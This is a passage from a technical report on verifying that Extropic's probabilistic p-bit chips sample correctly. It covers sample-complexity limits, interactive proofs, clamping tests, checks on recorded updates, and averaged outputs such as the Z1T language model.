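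The verifier is therefore looking for a 4% excess of repeats. If it expects C repeats, the count will vary by about √C from run to run, so a 4% excess exceeds this variation only when C is above about 625. Collecting that many repeats takes about 35√M samples. For other values of ε, the excess is 4ε², so the number of samples needed is proportional to √M/ε². *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression for identity testing in general, for the worst case over all specifications and without the constant factor.

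At ε = 0.1, the expression gives:

| p-bits | Samples needed | Time at 50 million samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁵ | 0.002 seconds |
| 40 | 10⁸ | 2 seconds |
| 60 | 10¹¹ | 36 minutes |
| 80 | 10¹⁴ | 25 days |
| 100 | 10¹⁷ | 71 years |

The times assume a rate of 50 million samples a second, which is about what Extropic quotes for Z1, and that every sweep gives an independent sample. If the network needs 1,000 sweeps between independent samples, 71 years becomes 71,000 years. Each further pair of p-bits doubles the number of samples needed, and for all 269,568 p-bits of a Z1 that number has more than 40,000 digits.

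A real device never matches its specification exactly, so a practical verifier would also want to accept small errors. This requires many more samples. For the fair-coin specification, the number rises from the order of √M to the order of M/log M, according to Canonne and colleagues.

### Distributions in which no state is likely

Some specifications are easier to test than fair coins, and in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018) worked out which are not. They studied experiments meant to show that a quantum machine can draw samples that no ordinary computer feasibly could. A sceptic would want proof, ideally from the samples alone, that the machine had sampled from the right distribution.

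If the probability of a machine's most likely outcome shrinks exponentially as the machine grows, the number of samples needed to test whether it samples from the correct distribution must grow exponentially, which makes the test impractical for a large machine. The proof covers even a verifier with unlimited computing power and a complete table of the correct probabilities, so a faster computer would not help.

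The proof builds on a formula by Valiant and Valiant for the number of samples that the best possible test needs. The formula leaves out the most likely state of the specified distribution, along with its least likely states up to a total probability of about ε. It raises each remaining probability to the power 2/3, adds up the results, raises the sum to the power 3/2, and divides by ε². This gives the number of samples, up to constant factors. The omitted states don't matter because an error of size ε in a single state, or in a group of states that should almost never occur, shows up in the counts after relatively few samples.

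For M equally likely states, the formula gives √M/ε² again. For other distributions, let p₀ be the probability of the most likely state. Every remaining probability x is at most p₀, so x^(2/3) is at least x·p₀^(−1/3). The remaining probabilities add up to nearly 1 when p₀ and ε are small, so the sum of the x^(2/3) terms is at least about p₀^(−1/3). Raising that to the power 3/2 gives 1/√p₀, so the verifier needs at least about 1/(ε²√p₀) samples. For common families of random quantum circuits on n qubits, Hangleiter and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4) for nearly all circuits. They stress that the cause is the spread of the distribution, not the difficulty of producing it. Tossing 100 fair coins is easy, for example, but certifying their distribution from samples alone would take an infeasible number of samples.

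The same bound covers many of the distributions that a user might program into a p-bit chip. Suppose every p-bit has at least a 1% chance of landing in either state at each update, whatever states its neighbours are in. Then the probability of any state of the network is a product of n conditional probabilities, each at most 0.99, so it can't exceed 0.99ⁿ. On a network the size of Z1, this makes 1/√p₀ at least 10⁵⁸⁸. With 16 neighbours, no biases and a temperature of 1, the condition holds whenever all the couplings are below about 0.14. With stronger couplings, this argument no longer rules out testing the distribution from its samples, but the distribution may still be untestable.

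The bound becomes weak when nearly every p-bit is almost frozen. If the smallest chance is 0.01% instead of 1%, the guaranteed value of 1/√p₀ for a Z1-sized network falls to about 700,000. A test can then be practical, as a smaller example shows. Suppose 100 unconnected p-bits each have an input of 2, which gives each a 98% probability of being +1. The state with every p-bit at +1 has a probability of 16%, and the states with at most five p-bits at −1 have a combined probability of 99%. There are 79 million such states, so by the formula a test needs at most about 900,000 samples at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. At its quoted rate, Z1 would produce them in a fiftieth of a second.

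However, a single likely state does not reduce the required number of samples enough. If a device should return all +1 half of the time and 100 fair coin flips the other half, p₀ is above 0.5, but the formula removes only the all +1 state, and testing the coin flips still takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples. Low-temperature networks used for optimization are the more natural exception, as long as only a modest number of low-energy states share most of the probability.

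### Assuming that the device is an Ising model

The faulty device in the coin example shifts 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities in an arbitrary pattern, which an ordinary hardware fault is unlikely to do. A verifier might assume that the samples come from some Ising model with the right connections, and that only the biases and couplings could be wrong. This leaves far fewer possible errors, and a set of averages is enough to detect them.

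Let θₖ stand for each specified bias and coupling divided by the temperature, and let aₖ be the correct average of the matching mᵢ or mᵢmⱼ. Let θ′ₖ and a′ₖ be the same quantities for the device. If P is the specified distribution, Q the device's distribution and D the KL divergence in nats, then

Σ (θₖ − θ′ₖ)(aₖ − a′ₖ) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P) ≥ 4ε²

whenever the total variation distance is at least ε. The inequality holds because a KL divergence is always at least twice the square of the total variation distance. A large error in the distribution therefore forces an error in at least one average.

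A network of 100 p-bits with 16 neighbours each has 100 biases and 800 couplings. If every θ is between −1 and 1, two values of the same θ differ by at most 2. At ε = 0.1, at least one of the 900 averages must then be off by 0.00002 or more. Measuring all of them precisely enough to detect an error that small takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ independent samples, or 46 minutes at the sampling rate used for the earlier 71-year estimate.

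But the verifier also has to know the correct averages to about five decimal places. For some networks, a known algorithm can supply them. *Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test by Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath for ferromagnetic models, in which every coupling favours agreement. The test runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. It relies on fast algorithms for simulating ferromagnetic models and requires all the biases to favour the same state.

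Networks with couplings of both signs can be much harder to test. Blanca and colleagues studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which are Ising models whose variables form two groups with connections only between the groups. Let β be the largest coupling strength (2|J|/T for the strongest coupling, in the notation used here), d the largest number of neighbours of any variable, and n the number of variables. They proved that if βd grows faster than log n, no polynomial-time identity test works for all such machines unless RP = NP. RP = NP would give fast randomized algorithms for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

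This hardness result holds even though the verifier sees every variable and there are no biases. It also holds when the verifier only has to tell a perfect match from an almost total mismatch, so the difficulty does not come from having to detect small errors. A similar result holds for ferromagnetic machines whose biases favour different states, under another standard conjecture.

An efficient test exists if βd grows no faster than log n. An algorithm by Klivans and Meka learns the couplings from a number of samples proportional to log n times exp(cβd), for some constant c, and the verifier can compare the learned couplings with the specification. Under this condition on βd, the exponential and the running time are both bounded by a power of n.

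A verifier can thus fail for lack of samples or for lack of computing power. For fair coins, the correct probabilities are trivial to compute, so the verifier lacks only samples. An hour of samples from a hard Boltzmann machine might contain all the evidence a verifier needs, but the verifier has no fast way to compute the correct averages. More chip time would therefore help to verify the coins but not the Boltzmann machine, for which the verifier needs more computers.

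None of these growth rates gives a threshold for a chip with 16 neighbours per p-bit. If the couplings are bounded, βd stays fixed while log n grows, so ever larger chips of this design fall on the efficient side. But an actual chip has a fixed size, and for Z1, log n is 12.5 and βd is 16 with couplings of 0.5 at a temperature of 1. Whether the learning algorithm is practical at that size depends on the constant in its exponent. If the constant is 1, exp(16) is 9 million samples, which take a fraction of a second to collect. If it is 2, exp(32) is 8 × 10¹³ samples, which take about 18 days. The hardness theorem doesn't give a threshold either. It implies only that any fast test fails on some machines in a growing family, so a particular network on a particular chip may still be easy to test.

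These tests assume that the samples follow an Ising model with the programmed connections, which can also be wrong. The quantum annealer tested by Jwa and colleagues returned samples with dependencies between variables that no choice of nearest-neighbour couplings could explain. Samples from a run that stops before it has mixed need not follow such a model either, and a dishonest prover can make up any list of samples.

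### Matching summary statistics

Without that assumption, correct averages are weak evidence that a device samples from the right distribution. For example, suppose three p-bits should behave like independent fair coins. If a device returns only (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), equally often, every p-bit has the right average and every pair has the right correlation. But half of the eight possible states never occur, so the total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.5.

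The trick works at any size. With 100 p-bits, the device can set 99 of them by fair coin tosses and choose the last so that the number of −1s is always even. Any 99 of the p-bits then look perfectly random. A verifier who multiplied all 100 states together would find the fault within a few samples, because the product would always be +1. But the prover could have used a different rule, and there are far too many possible rules for the verifier to try every one.

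Researchers faced this problem when they looked for ways to check random quantum circuits. The leading proposal was cross-entropy, the average of log(1/p) over the samples, where p is the correct probability of each sample. A supercomputer can calculate p for the few samples that a device returns if the circuit is small enough. However, *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (Bouland, Fefferman and colleagues, 2018) gives a distribution that has an almost perfect cross-entropy score but is arbitrarily far from the correct distribution in total variation distance.

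The equivalent score on a p-bit network is the average energy. In a Boltzmann distribution, log(1/p) equals E/T plus a constant that is the same for every state, so checking the average energy also checks the cross-entropy. In the two-p-bit network from the first section, with a coupling of 1, the correct average energy is −0.993. A prover could get exactly this average by returning (+1, +1) 49.3% of the time and (−1, −1) the rest of the time, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution would be 0.27. On a large network, a prover could match the correct average with a short list of states, some with energy below the average and some above it, and the total variation distance would be close to its maximum.

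Comparing the whole range of energies would catch that prover, but not one who finds a few states at each energy and returns them in the right proportions. Similarly, Bouland and colleagues describe a classical random process that comes close to the "Porter-Thomas" shape, a characteristic pattern in how many outcomes of a random quantum circuit have probabilities of each size. Some researchers had suggested this shape as a signature of quantum behaviour. Bouland and colleagues conclude that a useful check has to take account of which outcomes have which probabilities.

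These imitations usually lack variety, which entropy measures. Among all distributions with a given average energy, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy. In the two-p-bit example, the correct entropy is 0.95 nats and the imitation's is 0.69. If a verifier knew that a device had both the right average energy and the right entropy, it could accept the device's distribution as correct. Hangleiter and colleagues mention a similar guarantee for cross-entropy when the device's entropy is at least as high as the target's. But estimating entropy generally takes on the order of M/log M samples, which is more than an identity test needs.

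Summary statistics are more useful when the verifier suspects a specific shortcut. Telling apart two known distributions separated by a distance of ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε² samples, no matter how many states there are. A customer who suspects that the provider ran 10 sweeps instead of 1,000 could simulate both, if the network can be simulated, and look for an average that differs between them. A pass would show only that this shortcut is unlikely.

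### Getting help from the prover

Besides handing over samples, the prover could make claims about the device's distribution and answer questions about them. In an interactive proof, an honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest one should almost never get a false claim accepted, however it answers. The verifier still needs its own trusted supply of samples from the device, because if the prover can substitute samples from elsewhere, the exchange proves nothing about the chip. Separate methods, such as certified randomness, address the problem of establishing where samples came from.

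*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced proofs of proximity for distributions. In one of its examples, the prover claims that a device never visits more than half of its M states. Without the prover's help, checking this claim takes on the order of M/log M samples. If the prover supplies a list of the states that can occur, the verifier needs only about 1/ε samples and rejects if any sample is not on the list. The list is extremely long, but the number of samples no longer depends on M.

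The verifier can question the prover instead of using the list. Suppose the states are numbered, and the prover claims that no two consecutive numbers can both occur. The verifier draws a few samples, secretly adds 1 to about half of them, sends the results to the prover, and asks for the original numbers. If the claim is true, only one of the two possible originals can occur, so the prover always knows the answer. If the claim is badly wrong, the prover sometimes has to guess, and will probably make a mistake within a few questions. A test without the prover needs at least about √M samples.

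Neither method reduces the number of samples when the claim is that a device matches one particular distribution. Chiesa and Gur argue that the verifier already knows the specified distribution, so it can work out how an honest prover would answer and play both parts itself. This imitation succeeds if the device is correct and fails if the device is far off, because then no prover could succeed. Any proof of this kind would therefore give a test that uses the same number of samples and no prover. Canonne and colleagues confirm that the argument still holds with several provers. The argument applies only to the number of samples, so a prover might still reduce the verifier's computation.

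A prover does help with claims that many distributions could satisfy. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) gives two-message proofs for entropy, the number of states that can occur, the distance from the uniform distribution, and any other property that stays the same when the states are renamed. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extends this to any property that a computer can check efficiently from a full table of probabilities. That protocol takes four messages and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, so it protects only against cheaters with limited computing power.

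| Claim | Samples without a prover | Verifier's samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| All M states are equally likely | √M | √M |
| The entropy has a stated value | M/log M | √M |
| The distribution is far from uniform, as opposed to close to it | M/log M | A constant number |

The figures leave out ε and smaller factors. The saving on entropy also depends on whether the verifier keeps its random choices secret. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) reports that when the verifier reveals them all, the known protocol for properties of this kind uses about M^(2/3) samples instead of √M.

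The constant in the last row comes from Canonne and colleagues, who changed the task so that the prover shows that a distribution is far from a reference distribution, rather than that it matches one. In their example, the prover is a company that wants to convince a buyer that the data it sells is not just noise. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a sample from the reference or from the seller's distribution. It sends the sample to the prover, who has to guess which distribution it came from.

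The prover's best strategy is to name whichever of the two distributions gives that sample the higher probability. This is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions. An honest prover is therefore right 75% of the time if δ is 0.5, while no prover can be right more than 55% of the time if δ is 0.1. Over 200 consecutive rounds with a pass mark of 65%, the verifier makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time, however many states there are.

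The protocol is mostly unsuited to a chip operator, who wants to show that its device matches the specification. It can only show that the chip's output doesn't match some given distribution, such as fair coin tosses. On a Boltzmann network, though, the prover would make its guesses by checking whether each state's energy was below some threshold, which the verifier could do itself. An accuser might use the protocol to prove that a chip is far from its specification, but only if the verifier could draw correct samples to use as the reference and the accuser knew which states the faulty chip produces too often.

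The protocols that need √M samples are also impractical for large chips, because M is 2ⁿ and √M is still 2^(n/2). For 100 p-bits, the verifier needs about 10¹⁵ samples, before the factors for accuracy. The honest prover in Herman and Rothblum's 2024 protocol needs on the order of M samples to learn the distribution, which would take 800 trillion years for 100 p-bits at 50 million samples a second. The prover might already know the distribution from another source, such as an exact formula, but a formula for the specification doesn't describe a faulty device.

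*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples by giving the verifier stronger access to the device. The verifier can name two states and have the device return one of them, with the same relative odds as in the full distribution. With a prover's help, the number of such queries grows only as a power of log M, or a power of n for a chip with n p-bits. The messages between prover and verifier still contain about √M states, which is roughly 14 petabytes for 100 p-bits before counting the remaining factors.

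Comparing pairs of samples cannot replace the prover here, because it gives only relative probabilities. Biswas and colleagues compare a device that is uniform over √M states with one uniform over M^(1/4) states. Any two samples from the same device are equally likely, so comparing them does not show how many states the device can reach.

When the specification gives every probability, the verifier doesn't need a prover for this. Biswas and colleagues cite an identity test that uses on the order of √(log M)/ε² pairwise queries, which is about a thousand for 100 p-bits at ε = 0.1. The test assumes that the device can sample from any given pair of states. A p-bit chip can do this directly only when the two states differ in a single p-bit, by clamping all the others.

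## Checking single random updates by clamping and recording

A verifier who sees only finished samples from a large chip needs too many of them to collect, on the order of √M for M equally likely states. Verification is much easier if the verifier can also control or observe individual p-bits. Once a p-bit's neighbours have fixed values, its next state is like a coin toss with a known bias, which is easy to test.

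### Testing one p-bit as a coin

Clamping holds chosen p-bits at fixed values while the others keep updating. If the verifier clamps all the neighbours of one p-bit, that p-bit's input x is fixed, and its states of −1 and +1 should average tanh(x), the formula Extropic gives for Z1's p-bits. The average of N independent draws has a standard error of √((1 − tanh²x)/N), which is 1/√N at x = 0. There, a shift of 0.01 in the average equals four standard errors when N = (4/0.01)² = 160,000. At 50 MHz, 160,000 draws take 3.2 milliseconds.

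A correct p-bit deviates by at least four standard errors in about one test in 16,000. Z1 would have 269,568 p-bits, so testing them all at that threshold would raise about 17 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the verifier has to set the threshold at about 5.2 standard errors. Detecting a shift of 0.01 reliably then takes about 520,000 draws, or 10 milliseconds. The verifier can test p-bits that aren't connected to each other at the same time.

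The test is most sensitive when the neighbours' influences nearly cancel. An error of 0.01 in the input x shifts the average by 0.01 at x = 0 but by only 0.0007 at x = 2, where detecting it takes 14 times as many draws. Sixteen neighbours have 65,536 possible settings, and trying them all at 3.2 milliseconds each takes three and a half minutes per p-bit. If the p-bit follows the formula, 17 well-chosen settings are enough to find its bias and 16 couplings, which are the only unknowns. Flipping one neighbour at a time would also show whether connections on Z1 share coupling values. Such sharing could explain why Extropic lists so few coupling parameters.

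These counts assume independent draws. Extropic found that a p-bit's autocorrelation on X0 decays roughly exponentially, so readings one relaxation time apart would have a correlation of 0.37. The verifier would need 346,000 such readings to match 160,000 independent draws, or 177,000 if the readings were three relaxation times apart.

Researchers have made measurements of this kind on real p-bits. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) reports the first spintronic (magnetic) p-bit built directly on a silicon chip and shows that an input voltage controls its average output. Like Extropic's response curve for X0, this result is for a single p-bit that isn't part of a network.

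In a large network, small errors in each p-bit add up. Suppose a chip the size of Z1 should produce independent fair coin tosses, but every p-bit's average is off by 0.01. The total variation distance between the chip's distribution and the correct one is then 0.99. To reduce it to 0.1, the averages would have to be within about 0.0005 of zero, and detecting a shift that small takes 68 million draws per p-bit, or 1.4 seconds. The test is still quick, but an analog chip probably can't stay that accurate. A realistic specification for such a chip may therefore have to set a tolerance for each update rather than for the whole distribution.

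### Clamping as conditional sampling

Theorists call this kind of access conditional sampling because the verifier fixes the values of some variables and samples the others given those values. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which all variables but one are fixed.

The test takes a full sample from the device and picks one variable at random. It fixes all the other variables at their values in that sample, redraws the chosen one repeatedly, and compares the results with the specified probability. It then repeats this with new samples and variables. It checks a few cases with many draws each to catch small, widespread errors, and many cases with a few draws each to catch large, rare ones.

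Whether this is enough depends on a property of the specified distribution called approximate tensorization of entropy. With this property, any large error in the joint distribution must produce visible errors in the redraws of single variables. Specifically, the KL divergence of any other distribution from the specified one is at most a constant C times the sum of the average divergences in each variable's redraw. For independent variables, C is 1.

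When the property holds with a constant C, the number of redraws grows roughly in proportion to n/ε, where n is the number of variables and ε is the KL divergence to detect. A total variation distance of 0.1 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.02, and setting ε to 0.02 for a network the size of Z1 makes n/ε 13.5 million. The logarithmic factors in the proof raise this to about 6 × 10¹⁰ redraws, which would take 20 minutes at 50 MHz, ignoring constant factors.

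The verifier also needs only the formula for one p-bit, not the network's correct averages, which can be infeasible to calculate for networks with strong couplings of both signs. Blanca and colleagues proved that no test with this access can do much better. In their hardest example, the variables should be fair coins, but the device instead pairs them up and gives each pair a correlation of about ε/√n, where ε is now the total variation distance. On a Z1-sized network with ε = 0.1, each clamped p-bit would differ from a fair coin by only about 0.0002.

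*Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a device can provide this access without a special clamping circuit. The verifier loads a full state, lets the device perform one random update, and keeps the result if the device updated the chosen variable. The verifier must be able to tell which variable the device redrew, even when its value stayed the same.

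However, the theorem assumes that the redraws and the full samples come from the same distribution, and on a chip they may not. Suppose the two p-bits with a coupling of 3 and a bias of 0.5 on the first start at (−1, −1) and stop after 100 sweeps. Among the final samples with the second p-bit at −1, the first is +1 in 0.27% of cases. If the verifier clamps the second p-bit at −1 and redraws the first, the first is +1 in 0.67% of cases, as specified. The short run passes even though its samples are wrong, because clamping tests the chip's update rule.

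### Errors that no single p-bit shows

Approximate tensorization fails for many distributions with separate clusters of likely states. Suppose 100 p-bits should be mostly +1 half of the time and mostly −1 the other half, but the device spends 90% of its time in the mostly +1 cluster. The total variation distance is 0.4, yet almost every redraw has the right probability, because the device samples correctly within each cluster.

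Blanca and colleagues found the threshold coupling strength for efficient testing of Ising models without biases in which every coupling has the same strength and favours disagreement. If no variable has more than d neighbours, the critical value of J/T is −½ ln(d/(d − 2)), or about −0.067 for d = 16. The single-variable test is efficient for weaker couplings, but for stronger ones no polynomial-time test works for all such networks unless RP = NP. The hardness proof requires d to be sufficiently large and doesn't establish whether 16 is large enough. It also concerns the worst possible wiring rather than Z1's.

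In the proof, a device samples correctly except that it never visits certain states. Those states correspond to divisions of a network that reach a given Max-Cut score. To know whether the device skips any states, the verifier would have to find out whether such a division exists, which is believed to be hard.

For a distribution made of several known clusters, each of which satisfies the condition by itself, Gay and colleagues keep the single-variable checks and add a test on full samples. For each sample, the verifier calculates the probability that it belongs to each cluster and draws a cluster label with those probabilities. The verifier then compares the frequencies of the labels with the specified weights. In the 100-p-bit example, 100 independent samples would be enough, because a correct device puts about 50 of them in the mostly +1 cluster, give or take 5, and the faulty device puts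 about 90 there.

The extra test takes little work, but the verifier must know what the clusters are and how much weight each should have. Someone who designed the network around a few patterns may know this, but usually nobody does for a network trained on real data.

### Clamping groups of p-bits

The verifier can also clamp only some of the p-bits and sample the rest together, which theorists call subcube conditioning. In *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning*, Canonne, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it to test for fair coins with √n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

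Their example shows why clamping helps. A device returns only some state x and its exact opposite, equally often, so every p-bit averages zero, as a fair coin should. If the verifier clamps one p-bit, all the others become fixed, and their averages jump to −1 or +1. The general test clamps a random group of p-bits at values taken from a real sample and checks the averages of the rest.

Subcube conditioning can also replace approximate tensorization. Blanca and colleagues give a test that needs about n/ε queries for any specification that lets the verifier calculate a variable's probability when only some of the others are fixed. The verifier can do this for tree-shaped networks and for weak couplings, but in a general Ising model this calculation can be as hard as calculating the averages.

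Some tests with this access can also tolerate small errors. Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, give a test that accepts distances below ε₁ and rejects distances above ε₂ with about n³/(ε₂ − ε₁)⁵ queries. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) estimates the distance itself, to within ζ, with about n²/ζ⁴ queries. The table compares the costs at a total variation distance of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

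| What the verifier can do | Task | Queries for 100 p-bits | Queries for 269,568 p-bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| See finished samples | Test fair coins | 10¹⁷ | More than 40,000 digits |
| Redraw one p-bit with the rest clamped | Test a distribution with approximate tensorization (C = 1) | 5,000 | 13 million |
| Clamp any group | Test fair coins | 1,000 | 52,000 |
| Clamp any group | Estimate the distance from a known distribution | 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

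Among the queries in these rows, redrawing one p-bit takes a single update on a chip, while sampling a large unclamped group takes a run long enough for that group to mix. If the group has separate clusters, the query can fail for the same reason as the original job. These tests were designed for samplers that can answer such queries correctly, but a chip under suspicion may not.

### Recording the run

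The verifier can record updates as they happen, instead of interrupting the job, and score each one. The score is the p-bit's new state minus its predicted average, tanh(x), where the neighbours' recorded states determine x.

In the two-p-bit network with a coupling of 1, suppose both p-bits start at −1. The first has a predicted average of −0.46, so if it becomes +1, its score is 1.46. The second then has a predicted average of 0.76, so if it also becomes +1, its score is 0.24. On a correct chip, each score averages zero and has a variance of 1 − tanh²(x). The total here is 1.70, which is not unusual for a standard deviation of 1.10.

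The variances add over updates, even when successive states resemble each other, because each update should use fresh noise. The verifier therefore doesn't have to correct for autocorrelation, as it would if it counted visits to states, and it can score a run that has not mixed.

A single total for the chip would let errors in different p-bits cancel, so the verifier should keep a total for each p-bit. For each connection, it can also add up the scores multiplied by the neighbour's state. If a p-bit's coupling to that neighbour is too high, this total drifts upwards. Multiplying the scores by the p-bit's own previous state reveals memory in the circuit. If memory only makes a p-bit sometimes keep its old state instead of redrawing it, the chip still samples from the Boltzmann distribution, but each sweep mixes less than the operator claims.

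By Extropic's figures, Z1's data link is too slow to carry the full record off the chip. The chip's 269,568 p-bits would produce about 13.5 terabits per second at 50 MHz, but the link carries only 25.6 gigabits per second, about 0.2% of that. These rates and the calculations that follow are based on the company's figures for Z1, not on measurements. The link could carry about 95,000 full snapshots per second, or one about every 530 sweeps. Snapshots that far apart show the distribution but not the individual updates.

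Random spot checks need much less data. To score one update, the verifier needs 17 bits: the states of the 16 neighbours and the new state of the p-bit. The link could carry about 1.5 billion such checks each second, covering one update in 9,000. If the chip also has to identify the p-bit, each check needs another 19 bits and the rate falls to about 710 million per second.

At the higher rate, each p-bit would get about 5,600 checks a second and reach 160,000 in 29 seconds. If the operator can spare only 1% of the link, collecting the same number of checks would take 48 minutes. This is still practical for a job that runs for days, if the chip can select individual p-bits and record their neighbours' states at the moment of the update.

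Adding up the scores on the chip would save more. Each p-bit would have 17 totals, one for itself and one for each of its 16 neighbours. At 32 bits per total, that comes to 147 megabits, which the link could send in 6 milliseconds. The chip would need extra circuits for this, and the verifier would have to trust them.

### From correct updates to a correct run

The distribution can be wrong even when every update follows the right formula. For example, two p-bits with a coupling of 1 and no biases should agree 88% of the time. If they update simultaneously, each responds to the other's old state, and in the long run they agree only 50% of the time. Each p-bit still passes a clamping test, because the test holds its neighbour fixed. A recording reveals the fault only if it includes the timing, which the verifier needs to determine which neighbour states each update should have used.

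Onizawa and Hanyu (2026), in *A Unified Performance–Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines*, simulated this problem on Max-Cut networks of 800 to 2,000 nodes. When a large share of the p-bits updated nearly simultaneously, the energy oscillated instead of settling. Halving each p-bit's update rate made the energy much smoother. With unsynchronized updates, results worsened rapidly as the signal delay approached the time between updates, because p-bits were using outdated inputs. The study measured solution quality, not sampling accuracy, but outdated inputs would affect both. Z1 is designed to avoid this problem. Extropic describes its method as chromatic Gibbs sampling, in which only unconnected p-bits update together.

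Correct updates also do not show that the run has mixed. Two p-bits with a coupling of 5 and no biases have about a 91% chance of staying in their starting cluster for 1,000 sweeps, and their scores will look normal throughout. The usual check is to measure autocorrelation, preferably of several quantities, such as energy and overall alignment. This fails if the run never leaves one cluster, because fluctuations within the cluster can have a short autocorrelation time. Starting runs from opposite states is a better check, because their averages should agree if the network has mixed.

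Approximate tensorization implies fast mixing as well as efficient testing, so a verifier who knows that the specification has this property can calculate how many sweeps are enough. For known mixtures, Gay and colleagues proved that Gibbs sampling also mixes quickly if it starts from enough independent, correct samples, with more needed as the number of components grows. This result helps only if the verifier already has such samples and doesn't need the chip to produce them.

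Another hidden fault is shared noise. Two unconnected p-bits that should behave like independent fair coins may always agree if they use the same noise, even though each passes its own test. Digital designs can reduce this risk by giving each p-bit a separate pseudorandom generator, as in the 100,000-p-bit FPGA design from *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026). On an analog chip, a common power supply could correlate p-bits even if they have separate noise sources.

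To detect shared noise, the verifier can multiply the scores of two p-bits from the same update step. The product should average zero. If the p-bits are fair coins, 160,000 independent pairs of scores are enough to detect a correlation of 0.01 at four standard errors. But Z1 has 36 billion pairs of p-bits, so a verifier who tests them all has to raise the threshold to about seven standard errors. Pairwise tests also miss patterns that appear only in groups of three or more.

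Faults with a common cause are easier to find. If every pair of p-bits had a correlation of 0.0001, the variance of the sum over the whole chip would be 28 times too large. The verifier can apply the same test to p-bits in one core or along one power line, where a shared disturbance is most likely.

Finally, the chip may behave differently during a test. A dishonest operator could run the p-bits properly only when it recognizes a test, and an honest chip may be cooler or have a steadier supply voltage when most of its p-bits are clamped. The verifier can address both problems by hiding the checks in ordinary work. Extropic's design for running language models on Z1 would suit this fairly well, because it clamps inputs and draws 32 samples in each of 25 successive steps for every token, or piece of text. For one p-bit, 32 samples give a standard error of about 0.18, so the verifier would have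 to combine 5,000 such steps to reach 160,000 draws. It could instead combine the p-bits within a step. A step with 512 outputs gives 16,384 draws, enough to detect a shift of 0.03 shared by those p-bits.

The verifier can prepare these checks in advance. Gay and colleagues note that their test works with a random list of states and variables chosen beforehand, so later checks don't have to depend on earlier results. If the operator cheats on 1% of jobs and each check reliably exposes cheating in its own job, 300 randomly placed checks have about a 95% chance of catching it.

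For recordings, the operator must not know which updates the verifier will inspect until those updates have happened. Storing every update so that the verifier can choose later is impractical, since an hour of Z1's updates would fill about 6 petabytes. But the chip could hold each state for one more clock cycle in a 34-kilobyte buffer and receive the verifier's selection only then. It would have to export the selected bits before the next state overwrote them.

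## Outputs that are averages or solutions

The verifier needs access to the chip while it runs to check single updates, but often doesn't need it when the output is an average or the solution of an equation. These outputs have a correct value, and noise only makes the chip's result an approximation of it. Much of the AI work that companies propose for these chips has outputs of this kind.

### How far two honest averages can differ

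The average of N independent samples has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of one sample (at most 1 for a p-bit). The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N), because both are noisy. If the prover and verifier each honestly average 10,000 samples of a p-bit with a mean near zero, their results therefore differ by less than 0.028 in 95% of cases. If the verifier can calculate the exact mean, only the prover's noise remains, and the 95% limit falls to 0.020.

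If a result has many outputs, the verifier can run a sharper test by dividing each error by its standard error, squaring the ratio, and averaging the squares. On an honest run this average is close to 1, and for 500 outputs it stays between about 0.87 and 1.13 in 95% of cases. If the prover drew only a quarter of the promised samples, the average is near 4. If the prover calculated the means on an ordinary computer without adding noise, it is near 0.

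More samples can narrow the tolerance band only so far, because two analog chips with slightly different p-bits will converge to slightly different averages however long they run. The specification therefore needs a fixed allowance for hardware differences as well as one for sampling noise.

### Z1T, a language model built from averages

The most detailed proposal for using averages is Z1T, a family of small language models that Extropic published in September 2026. Most of the computation in a neural network happens in layers that multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W, add biases b, and apply a nonlinear function to the result. Z1T uses tanh as that function because the average output of a p-bit with clamped neighbours is already the tanh of its input.

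Extropic first encodes each input number in four p-bits, which add or subtract 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. An input of 0.3 becomes (+1, +1, −1, −1), since 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 ≈ 0.281 is the nearest of the 16 available values. To multiply this input by a weight of 2, the chip couples the four p-bits to an output p-bit with strengths of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Each output p-bit has 16 couplings, so it can depend on four inputs.

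With a bias of 0.1, the output p-bit has an input of 0.6625 and a mean of tanh(0.6625) = 0.580. If 0.3 were not rounded to 0.281, the mean would be tanh(0.7) = 0.604. The standard error of the mean over the design's 32 readings is 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a mean near zero.

The rounding error of 0.024 is much smaller than this noise, but it is the same on every run, so averaging reduces the noise and not the rounding error. A verifier whose specification omitted the rounding would see a clear discrepancy after about 600 repeats of the same layer with the same inputs, and might accuse an honest prover. Extropic's reported losses for its trained models also omit this rounding, so they are for a slightly different model from the one that would run on the chip.

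Extropic converts noise into bits of precision with the formula

k ≤ ½ log₂ N − log₂ σ

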